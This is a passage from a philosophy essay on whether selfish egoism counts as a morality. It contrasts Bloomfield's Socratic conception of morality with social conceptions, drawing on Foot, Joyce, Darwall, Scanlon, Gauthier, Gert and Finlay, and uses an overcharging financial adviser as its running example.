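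The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a different condition, that a person's own morality cannot be a guide he would prefer others not to follow. Someone with a very demanding code can meet this condition even if he thinks the code is too hard for most people. He may not want them to try to follow it, in case they fail badly, but he would be willing for them to succeed. The free rider would be unwilling for others to succeed in copying him, because he would lose 3 for each person who did.

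An ordinary egoist would lose 3 as well, so this condition excludes her too, although she passes the universalizability test. It may also exclude some codes that most people would call moralities. For example, a man who believes he must avenge his brother would much prefer that the other family felt no duty to avenge its own members. One could answer that his code applies only to his own family, and that he wants all of them to follow it, but then the free rider can say that his own code applies only to himself.

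### Hand-clasping

Bloomfield holds that not just any rule can be a morality, even if a morality need not be universalizable or show concern for others. He uses an example from Philippa Foot's "Moral Beliefs" (1958–9), in which someone thinks it morally good to clasp one's hands three times in an hour. Foot was arguing against Hare and others who based moral language on approval and disapproval, because their theories seemed to allow people to approve morally of anything. She thought that, without some special background, we could no more understand someone who commended hand-clasping as the act of a good man than someone who took pride in the sky's being blue.

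Philosophers often read Foot as requiring morality to have a certain content, but Bloomfield thinks her argument is purely formal. On his reading, a rule of life has to be something people could organize their lives around, and they could not organize their lives around hand-clasping.

This describes the simplest case well. Clasping one's hands three times takes a few seconds, and the rule gives no guidance for the rest of the hour. Egoism, by contrast, applies to every choice that affects one's interests. But a more devoted hand-clasper might give up a job that keeps his hands busy and wake himself every hour of the night. His life would certainly be organized around the rule. If we still hesitate to call it a rule of life, it is because we cannot see what good he thinks it does. In another paper of the same period, Foot herself connected morality with harm, advantage, benefit and importance,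 which is a requirement of content, although a thin one.

Egoists meet this requirement because they care about their own advantage. A critic may ask why Bloomfield should allow this much content and no more. Bloomfield could reply that we cannot understand a person as having values at all without some connection to benefit or importance, while anyone can understand why Carl wanted to be rich.

### Room for an amoralist

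Philosophers call someone who understands moral judgments but does not care about them an "amoralist". Bloomfield's definition may rule out such a person, because if a morality is whatever finally governs someone's life, then even a man who says he has no use for morality has one.

In the 2008 introduction, Bloomfield says that on the Socratic conception selfish egoism is a form of morality. Two pages later he describes egoists who accept that conception but think that morality almost always leads away from their own good, and who therefore reject morality "whenever it is inconvenient". If an egoist's morality is her policy of serving herself, it is hard to see how it could lead away from what she takes to be her own good. Presumably these egoists reject *conventional* morality, Bloomfield's 2019 phrase for what the free rider wants other people to accept. This reading removes the contradiction,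 but it suggests that even a defender of the Socratic conception finds it natural to use "morality" in the social sense.

The definition does allow for some amoralists. One is a person who does whatever he feels like from one hour to the next, since he has no rule of life. Another is a man who always looks after himself but never thinks that he *ought* to, because Bloomfield requires a person's moral values to be prescriptive. Medlin made a similar distinction when he said that indifference to morals is not a perverse morality. So if Carl only liked money, he was an amoralist, but if he believed that he ought to take every safe opportunity to enrich himself, he had a morality. It might be hard to tell which was true of him, and the difference would not have changed how much his clients lost.

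Bloomfield has a harder time accommodating a thief who says "I know that stealing is wrong, but I don't care." Suppose she has thought about how to live and concluded that she ought, all things considered, to steal. On the social conception, her remark is easy to understand, because she recognizes a moral requirement and gives it no weight.

Bloomfield cannot take the thief to mean that her own morality forbids stealing, since it recommends stealing, or that ultimate morality forbids it. Ultimate morality is her own rule of life with the mistakes removed, so if she knew that it forbade stealing, she would know that she was mistaken in thinking she ought to steal. The remaining possibility is that she means other people call stealing wrong, as some thieves probably do. Others seem to mean exactly what they say, and the definition rules this out, which counts against it.

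### Whether the definition can come first

These arguments assume that we can say what a morality is before we decide what is moral. Dale Dorsey challenged that assumption in "Moral Distinctiveness and Moral Inquiry" (2016), which asks what distinguishes moral evaluation from judging whether an act is prudent, polite or sportsmanlike. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'moral inquiry'*, Dorsey argues that we cannot answer this question before substantive inquiry into the content of moral reasons and requirements.

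If he is right, we would have to investigate which reasons are moral before we could exclude the egoist on the ground that morality is by nature about other people. Bloomfield finds the argument persuasive and applies it to definitions that contain a normative principle, because we cannot choose between such definitions without arguing about the principles.

But Dorsey's conclusion covers *any* account of what makes morality distinctive, and Bloomfield's own definition seems to be one, since it distinguishes morality from etiquette, for example, by morality's final authority. If we cannot know in advance that morality concerns other people, it is unclear how we can know in advance that it is whatever has final authority for a person. Dorsey's conclusion also fits badly with the 2008 introduction, in which Bloomfield said that philosophers must settle the dispute between the two conceptions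 *before* constructing theories.

Bloomfield could reply that he and Dorsey are asking different questions. Dorsey asks what makes an evaluation moral, while Bloomfield, when he discusses Hitler, asks what makes a set of values somebody's morality. A biographer can describe her subject's morality without deciding what anyone ought to do. This reply seems adequate for the claim that Carl had a morality. It does not help with the claim that the alcoholic has a *moral* reason to stop drinking, because that claim is about which reasons are moral, and on Dorsey's view we cannot settle it by definition.

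### Ethics without morality

One might try to settle the matter by saying that Carl has an ethics but not a morality. Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction in *Morality and Happiness*, a 2011 essay in The New York Review of Books. He used "moral" for standards about how we ought to treat others and "ethical" for standards about how we ought to live ourselves. He acknowledged that many people use one or both words more broadly, but thought they would still need the distinction in some form to ask whether our desire to lead good lives justifies our concern with what we owe to others.

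Dworkin read Hobbes as holding that self-interest, and therefore survival, is the greatest good. He called this a "putative ethics" and an unsatisfactory one, because for most of us survival is not enough for living well. He treated this self-interested ethics as a bad answer to the question of how to live, much as Bloomfield does.

He also distinguished between having a good life and living well, which means striving for a good life within the limits that human dignity imposes. A person who turns down a job in cigarette advertising and stays poor may have a worse life than if he had taken it, and yet live well. Carl may have had a good life without living well.

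Bernard Williams also separated ethics from morality, but his distinction is less generous to the egoist. He regarded morality as a particular system within ethics, one that gives a special place to obligation and to universal concern. He recognized that any intelligible answer to Socrates' question could be called "ethical", even the baldest egoism, but he advised against this usage because he thought that our idea of the ethical, though vague, involves the needs and claims of other people. On his usage, Carl had neither a morality nor an ethics, though he did have an answer to the question of how to live. Still, Williams said that it hardly matters whether we call the doctrine that everyone ought to pursue their own interests an ethical system.

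Dworkin's distinction between ethics and morality concerns subject matter, and by itself it does not exclude egoism from morality. Carl thought he ought to treat other people in whatever way profited him most. That is a standard for the treatment of others, just as the Golden Rule is. To deny that it is a *moral* standard, we have to add that moral standards give other people's interests some weight of their own. Dworkin might well have added this, since he remarked that most of us do not think our reasons for being moral depend even on our long-term interests. But the exclusion would then rest on Frankena's requirement of content, and using separate words for ethics and morality provides no argument for that requirement. Only a castaway, who has nobody to treat well or badly, would have an egoistic ethics and no morality simply because of the difference in subject matter.

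### What people call moral

Bloomfield appeals to the fact that people speak of bad moral values. His opponents can point out that people also say a ruthless man has no morals.

*Doing Moral Philosophy Without Normativity* quotes Darwall's explanation of why Bloomfield's evidence may prove little. Darwall says that when we speak of an individual's morality, we mean the norms and values that person accepts, which social scientists can study as they study customs. But philosophers now use "morality" for something essentially normative, which is different from what any person or group happens to accept. According to the article, Darwall captures the prevailing outlook of the profession, though he does not quite speak for all of it.

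The word "diet" also has two uses. A man who lives on potato chips has a terrible diet, but he is not on a diet. Bloomfield can say that Carl had a morality in the sense that this man has a diet. It does not follow that philosophers who ask what morality requires are asking how to live.

Psychologists have a practical reason to study usage, because they need to separate moral judgments from others when they design questionnaires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elliot Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. People think a conventional wrong is wrong only because of a custom or an authority. They think a moral wrong is serious and wrong regardless of custom, and they explain it by harm, rights or justice. Drinking oneself to death doesn't clearly fit either category, since it is serious and harmful but violates nobody else's rights. Edouard Machery and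 Ron Mallon doubt that the features Turiel described occur together regularly enough to set moral norms apart.

Kurt Gray and his co-authors suggested in 2012 that people understand moral matters through a mental template of an intentional agent and a suffering patient. An alcoholic who harms only himself is both agent and patient, so it is unclear whether he fits the template. Even if he does not, people might still consider his drinking a moral matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that our template for dogs may include four legs and a tail, but we do not believe that an animal must have these to be a dog.

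Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that we cannot identify moral judgments by their content. Many people consider some harmless acts, such as burning a flag, morally wrong, and someone could grow up believing that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. This helps Bloomfield against anyone who says people use "moral" only where others stand to lose. It supports Bloomfield's claim about selfish people less, because a person who condemns shorts does not do so for his own advantage.

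The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that everything a society regards as a morality includes some concern with limiting harm to at least some people. That is unsurprising, since a society could hardly last if its members felt free to injure one another. But one person's rule does not have to hold a society together, so we can learn little about Carl from a generalization about societies.

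An experiment would have to distinguish two questions. One is whether people think it morally wrong to ruin one's own health, which bears on whether self-regarding reasons can be moral. The other is whether people think someone as selfish as Carl has a morality. A person could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second if she believed that we have duties to ourselves but that someone who recognized only those duties would not have a morality.

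The wording would also matter, because someone who says that Carl "had no morals" may mean either that he had no moral values or that he had very bad ones. Bloomfield agrees that Carl's values were very bad.

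## What follows for theories that tie morality to other people

When people say that Carl ought to have charged his clients correctly, most mean that he ought to have done so whether or not he cared about them. Richard Joyce, a moral error theorist, thinks nothing could make this true. He believes that people who make moral judgments claim an authority that nothing has, so all such judgments are untrue. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2001 book *The Myth of Morality* describes his method as looking for a "non-negotiable" commitment of moral discourse that turns out to be false.

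Joyce explains with two examples what makes a commitment non-negotiable. When physicists discovered that no two events are absolutely simultaneous, people kept the word "simultaneous", because a relative notion served the same purposes for anyone moving at ordinary speeds. When people stopped believing in diabolical powers, they could have kept the word "witch" for women who lived on the margins of village life. But they had used the word to condemn women for evil magic and to justify killing them, and it could no longer serve that purpose, so we say there never were any witches. Joyce thinks wrongness is like witchcraft, and that any substitute without morality's special authority would be only "schmorality".

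### Joyce on moral authority

Joyce holds that moral demands are both inescapable and authoritative, meaning that they must apply to people whatever their goals and also give them a real reason to comply. He calls this combination "practical oomph". The rules of etiquette are inescapable in a weak sense, since a man who talks with his mouth full is rude even if he doesn't care about manners, but he may have no reason to stop. Joyce concedes that practical oomph may turn out to be "a kind of magical and indescribable quality", and he counts that against people who believe in moral facts.

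Bloomfield replies that this authority looks mysterious only on the social conception of morality. Philosophers first defined morality without reference to the agent's own good, and then had to explain why the agent should always be willing to sacrifice that good for it. Joyce shares their conception, since he takes morality to be about relations between people and describes moral judgment as a kind of social glue. Self-interest raises no comparable puzzle, because it is clear why a man with a toothache has a reason to see a dentist.

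Bloomfield proposes the same source for morality's authority. A person's ultimate morality is his rule of life with the mistakes removed, and following it would lead him to the best life he could have. Bloomfield compares it to a diet. Everyone needs protein and vitamins, but the best diet also depends on a person's age and health. Likewise, part of an ultimate morality is common to everyone and part is individual. Correcting the mistakes may also change what someone counts as a benefit. A person who could win an honor only by cheating may think he loses something by being honest, until he sees that an undeserved honor would be a cause for shame.

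Joyce had tried to block this move in 2006. He argued that even if nature gave all of us a desire for our own welfare, advice about how to satisfy it would still not be moral, because moral demands must be ones that people *cannot* evade by citing special goals, and it is not enough that people do not evade them.

Bloomfield answers that people cannot evade ultimate morality by citing special goals either. Carl may say that he prefers wealth, but everyone who is not self-destructive wants to live as well as possible, and ultimate morality prescribes how to do that. If people live best when they treat everyone with good will, ultimate morality would require the same actions from the same people as a Kantian's categorical imperatives. Bloomfield concludes that any remaining difference between the two has no practical effect and therefore cannot be a moral difference.

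Bloomfield's exception for self-destructive people creates a problem. If ultimate morality binds only those who want to live well, a man who has decided to drink himself to death can escape it by saying that he does not want to. Bloomfield suggests in a footnote that human nature may give people reasons to live well regardless of what they want. In that case the drinker cannot escape, but morality's authority over him no longer comes from his own wants, which were supposed to make that authority unmysterious. Joyce can't easily press this objection, however, because he allows an error theorist to accept that some things are bad for people and that they ought, prudentially, to avoid them.

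Joyce's better objection is that such an "ought" is not a moral one. He considers an SS guard who knowingly herded frightened Jewish children into the gas chambers. If moral badness is just imprudence, then the guard's actions were wrong primarily because he harmed himself, and the size of his crime depends on the size of that harm. Joyce calls this idea monstrous. It implies that the guard would have done nothing wrong if he had somehow avoided the harm to himself, and that he might even make amends by taking a relaxing holiday, since he was his own main victim.

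Bloomfield, who does not say that the guard's crime consisted in harming himself, could reply that the guard lived badly *because* of what he did to the children. That puts the explanation in the right order, but it means that the children's lives gave the guard a reason to stop that did not come from his own good. Eudaimonists faced the same choice over why Ruth should repay the widow. Showing that ultimate morality and the categorical imperative might recommend the same acts is not enough for Bloomfield, because people who condemn the guard also have a view about why he should not have acted as he did. Bloomfield himself says that the supposition about good will is only a possibility. To show that it is true of Carl, he needs something like his argument from self-respect.

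Success here would not refute error theory either. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, distinguishes three independent arguments in Joyce's more recent book and finds none persuasive. One is that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs. If that were right, it would be hard to see why our intuitions about the best life would be more reliable.

### What each conception has to prove

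The Socratic conception easily explains why a person's morality has authority over him, but it does not define his actual or ultimate morality by concern for his neighbors. Carl's morality had complete authority over him but did not protect his clients. His ultimate morality would have protected them only if cheating made his life worse, and showing that requires a theory of the good life.

The social conception makes protecting the clients part of the definition of morality, so a code that let Carl overcharge them whenever it was safe would not be a morality. But this definition gives Carl no reason to follow a code that protects them. Someone who holds the social conception has to find him a reason, perhaps in the fear of punishment or in the nature of rationality, or explain why morality doesn't need one. The Socratic conception includes Carl's reason to be moral in the definition, but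 its defenders have to argue that morality protects his clients.

The meaning of "Why be moral?" therefore depends on the conception of ethics. On the social conception, it means "Why should I take account of other people when doing so is to my disadvantage?" This is a substantial question, and "You have no sufficient reason to" is an intelligible answer. On the Socratic conception, if "moral" refers to ultimate morality, the question is why I should live as I ought to live, which hardly needs an answer.

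Carl will still ask whether living as he ought to live includes charging the right fees. Bloomfield grants that adopting the Socratic conception does not remove every conflict between a person's own interests and other people's. He says that the problem of justifying morality becomes the problem of working out which life is best. Carl can no longer say that morality is not for him, because he has given his own answer to the moralist's question and has to defend it, though his clients gain from this only if his answer is wrong.

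### Herbert Freeman's decision

Bloomfield also thinks the social conception leaves out considerations that belong to morality. His example is Herbert Freeman's decision to board the bus after Hurricane Katrina. In Spike Lee's film *When the Levees Broke* (2006), Freeman says he could either defy the National Guardsmen and get into trouble, or leave his mother's body behind and hope to handle things better later.

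According to Bloomfield, there was no presumption that Freeman's duty to his mother should take priority over his own safety and self-respect. Bloomfield says we have to be fair to ourselves as well as to others. He denies that this is only a dispute about words. He thinks the social conception would have required Freeman to discount or even silence his own interests, because it does not count them as moral.

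A social theorist can accept that this was a moral decision and that Freeman's safety mattered to it. A doctor choosing between two drugs may have to consider whether the patient can afford them. The price then bears on a medical decision, but it is not a medical consideration. In the same way, the danger to Freeman may have limited what he owed his mother without being a moral consideration itself. Scheffler's prerogatives would allow for that, so a social theorist need not claim that any consideration was silenced. Freeman's self-respect was at stake largely because of how armed men were treating him, and the social conception also takes morality to be about how people treat one another.

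An argument from Finlay supports this reply. Someone who holds back from the exit of a crowded, burning building so that others can escape may be foolish, but it would be odd to call him immoral. If morality required us to balance our own interests against other people's, giving ourselves too little weight would be as wrong as giving ourselves too much, but people do not judge it that way. If Freeman had ignored the rifles and gone back to his mother, many people would have called him reckless, but few would have said he had acted immorally.

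The asymmetry is probably not as firm as Finlay suggests. A friend might well tell Falk's woman with the demanding parent that she is being unfair to herself, and mean it as a moral criticism. If so, her case supports Bloomfield better than Freeman's does. But to show that a person's own interests create moral duties by themselves, Bloomfield needs a case in which nobody else has a claim, such as the solitary alcoholic, and the two sides still disagree about that case.

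### Darwall and the contractualists

Bloomfield observes that in Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) the first person "drops out completely". Darwall ties moral obligation to the demands that people have the standing to make of one another as equals. Suppose that one of Carl's clients discovers the overcharging and tells him to return her money. She is claiming something he owes her, not just pointing out, as any passer-by could, that she would be better off with it. She can blame him if he refuses, or let him off. Darwall's account describes well what Carl did to his clients, and describing the damage to his self-respect, if any, cannot replace it. The account may also explain why people hesitate over the alcoholic, since it is unclear who has the standing to demand that he stop.

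Carl may not recognize his client's standing. One could point out that he makes demands too, for example when a builder overcharges him, and that he cannot consistently deny other people the same right. This argument works against most cheats. But the consistent egoist is only annoyed when someone cheats him. He may threaten the builder or bargain with him, but he does not claim that the builder owes him anything. To show that he is mistaken, Darwall's defenders need an argument that does not rely on his making demands.

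Contractualists base morality on agreement. T. M. Scanlon holds that morality concerns a system of rules that nobody who wanted an informed and unforced general agreement could reasonably reject. Carl's clients could reasonably reject a rule that allowed undetected overcharging, so the theory protects them even if they have little power. But it appeals to people's desire to be able to justify themselves to others, which Carl lacks.

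David Gauthier starts from people more like Carl. He asks which rules self-interested people would accept because each of them gains when everyone complies. Carl then has a reason to take part, at least when others would find out if he didn't. But these rules may not protect people who have nothing to offer. David Hume had already imagined creatures who were rational but too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but we would not be under "any restraint of justice" toward them.

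Christopher Morris, who once defended a view of this kind, now rejects it because of a different example, a society with a hereditary caste of slaves, where slavery is immensely profitable and the owners feel compassion only for their own kind. The slaves would benefit from just cooperation, but the owners would lose. The view implies that this slavery is not unjust, which Morris finds unbelievable. Scanlon and Gauthier are both contract theorists, but Scanlon has more trouble giving Carl a reason, while Gauthier has more trouble protecting the weak.

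### Gert's public system

The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the definition of morality distinguishes two senses of the word, much as Darwall does. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behavior. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. The two can differ completely, and perhaps no society has ever endorsed morality in the normative sense.

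When Bloomfield says that selfish people have moralities, he is using "morality" in the descriptive sense. Ultimate morality is closer to the normative sense, but it is a corrected version of one person's rule, so it may differ from person to person and nobody else needs to endorse it.

Bernard Gert's own theory concerns the normative sense. He calls a system of norms "public" if everyone to whom it applies can know it and it is not irrational for any of them to follow it. Baier had also insisted that there could be no secret morality. Most games are public systems. Professional basketball is a formal one, because referees have the last word on what counts as a foul, while a pickup game is informal. Morality is also informal, since nobody has the authority to settle every moral disagreement. But no rational person can quit morality the way a player can quit basketball. Carl remains legitimately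 liable to sanctions for cheating unless he ceases to be a moral agent.

This makes morality inescapable without giving it the authority that Joyce has in mind. Endorsing a code, in Gert's sense, means advocating it, which even a hypocrite can do. A free-riding egoist may advocate rules against fraud more eagerly than anyone, because he profits from other people's honesty. So Carl could endorse morality and go on cheating, and Gert would not have to call him irrational. The entry describes a conception of rationality on which an act is irrational only if it increases the risk of harm to the agent without a compensating benefit for *someone*. Charging the right fees would have been rational, because it would have cost Carl money but benefited his clients. Cheating was probably rational too, because it benefited Carl. Gert can tell Carl that honesty would not be foolish and that others may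 punish him for cheating, but not that dishonesty would be irrational.

According to the entry, the definition of morality should probably not exclude conduct that affects only the agent, even if the correct moral theory turns out to exclude it. This concedes a good deal to Bloomfield, who complains that philosophers settle the question by definition. But the entry also expresses doubt that all moral agents would endorse rules about such conduct, and suggests that belief in these rules may be left over from the idea that God created us and that we must obey him. This does not explain why the Greeks valued temperance, since they could see without a divine command that drunkenness spoils a life. Bloomfield mentions that Elizabeth Anscombe made nearly the opposite charge in 1958, when she argued that *modern* morality had inherited its conception of its subject from belief in divine commands.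 Neither charge settles much, because a belief with a religious origin can still be true.

### Finlay's demanding morality

Finlay accepts an extreme form of the social conception. He thinks every "ought" is relative to some end. For example, if I-94 is the best route to Chicago, then you ought to take it in order to get there. The moral "ought" is relative, roughly, to the end that other people should not lack what is good for them.

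This makes morality very demanding. After the 2004 tsunami, many people in rich countries gave a few hundred dollars and felt they had done their part. Finlay points out that they could have sold their houses and given hundreds of thousands. If giving the smaller sum was morally good, giving the larger one was morally better. We do not normally call one option the best and then say you ought to choose another, so he concludes that they morally ought to have given the larger sum. He mentions Zell Kravinsky, who gave away millions of dollars and donated a kidney to a stranger. Finlay thinks other people do not blame us for doing less because they do less themselves, and our neighbors can require much less of us than morality does.

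One can accept that morality is entirely about other people without accepting all of this. If a moral requirement is something others have the standing to demand, as Darwall holds, the best act may go beyond what morality requires. Finlay partly accepts this possibility, since he allows that "obligation" may be narrower than "ought".

Finlay's account of authority bears more directly on the egoist. In *The Error in the Error Theory*, he agrees with Joyce that nothing has absolute authority but denies that moral judgments essentially presuppose it. He argues that even if people assume morality has such authority, the assumption does not affect whether what they say is true. It can be true that Carl ought to have charged the right fees, given the moral end, whether or not Carl cared about that end. Carl still could not escape other people's criticism, because his community expects everyone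 to treat that end as overriding. Joyce found this interpretation of morality implausible, and Finlay (2010) defended his objection to error theory against Joyce in *Errors upon Errors*.

If Finlay's position is coherent, Bloomfield is wrong that morality needs a mysterious authority whenever we conceive of it socially. Finlay does not have to explain why Carl must comply, because he does not believe that Carl must in any sense that goes beyond particular ends. The drawback is that Finlay can tell Carl only that Carl acted immorally. Finlay also rejects the plain "ought", so he thinks there is no further fact about whether Carl should have followed morality or self-interest. Which of the two mattered more to Carl is a question about his psychology.

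This does not help the rational egoist, because on Finlay's view self-interest has no special authority either. He says that most people care more about a nice house or lawn than about misery far away, and more about their favorite foods and sports teams than about some amount of their own future health. Someone who neglects his health for the Chicago Cubs may be doing what matters most to him, and the egoist has no neutral standard for telling him he is wrong.

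### Whether these are theories of justice

One could read these theories as accounts of justice, since morality on the social conception has roughly the same scope as justice. They would then give one part of the answer to how to live. Darwall's theory fits this reading well because it concerns what people can demand of one another. Scanlon's does too, as the title of his book *What We Owe to Each Other* suggests, and Finlay notes that Scanlon himself regards it as an account of only part of morality. Gert's theory fits fairly well, since his moral rules mostly forbid harm and he considers charity good but not required.

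Neither Finlay's own theory nor utilitarianism fits. In "The Trouble with Justice", Morris separates justice from benevolence by saying that we owe just acts to particular people but mostly choose when and whom to help. A stranger who lost her home in the tsunami may badly need my money without having a claim on me in particular. Anyone who reads the social theories as theories of justice will need another account of why we should help her.

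The new label also leaves open why anyone should be just. Prudence, courage and temperance are good for the person who has them, but justice is first of all good for others. Philippa Foot wrote in the 1950s that if we couldn't show that justice benefits the just person, we could no longer recommend it as a virtue. Morris thinks justice is too important to give up, but also that we sometimes have no reason to be just, or no reason of the right kind.

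Morris uses "a reason of the right kind" to mean what Joseph Raz calls a preemptive reason, one that replaces some of our other reasons instead of competing with them. If I owe you fifty dollars, I am supposed to repay you without weighing the debt against the dinner I could buy with the money. But justice works through general rules, and following a rule sometimes does no good. Hume's example is a man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a bigot. Morris imagines someone who finds neglected cash in an office drawer, knows that nobody will miss it, and spends it on his children's education. He thinks this person acts unjustly but doubts that there is always a preemptive reason against such acts, though he admits he isn't certain.

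Morris blames this problem on partiality in general, not on egoism. He describes a man who is generous to his friends, makes sacrifices for his family and city, and is never cruel. Such a man may still have no reason to refuse profits from companies that use prison labor in a distant dictatorship. So philosophers would still face the problem even if they refuted every egoist.

A theory of justice can therefore be right about what Carl owed his clients even if he lacked a sufficient reason to pay it. If its defenders also claim that he ought, in the plain sense, to have paid, they must argue that his clients' losses were a reason for him, as Ewing would have said, and that this reason outweighed his profit. A philosopher who starts from the question of how to live can adopt the same theory, but must show that justice belongs in the best life Carl could have had. This is nearly what Glaucon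 asked Socrates to prove.
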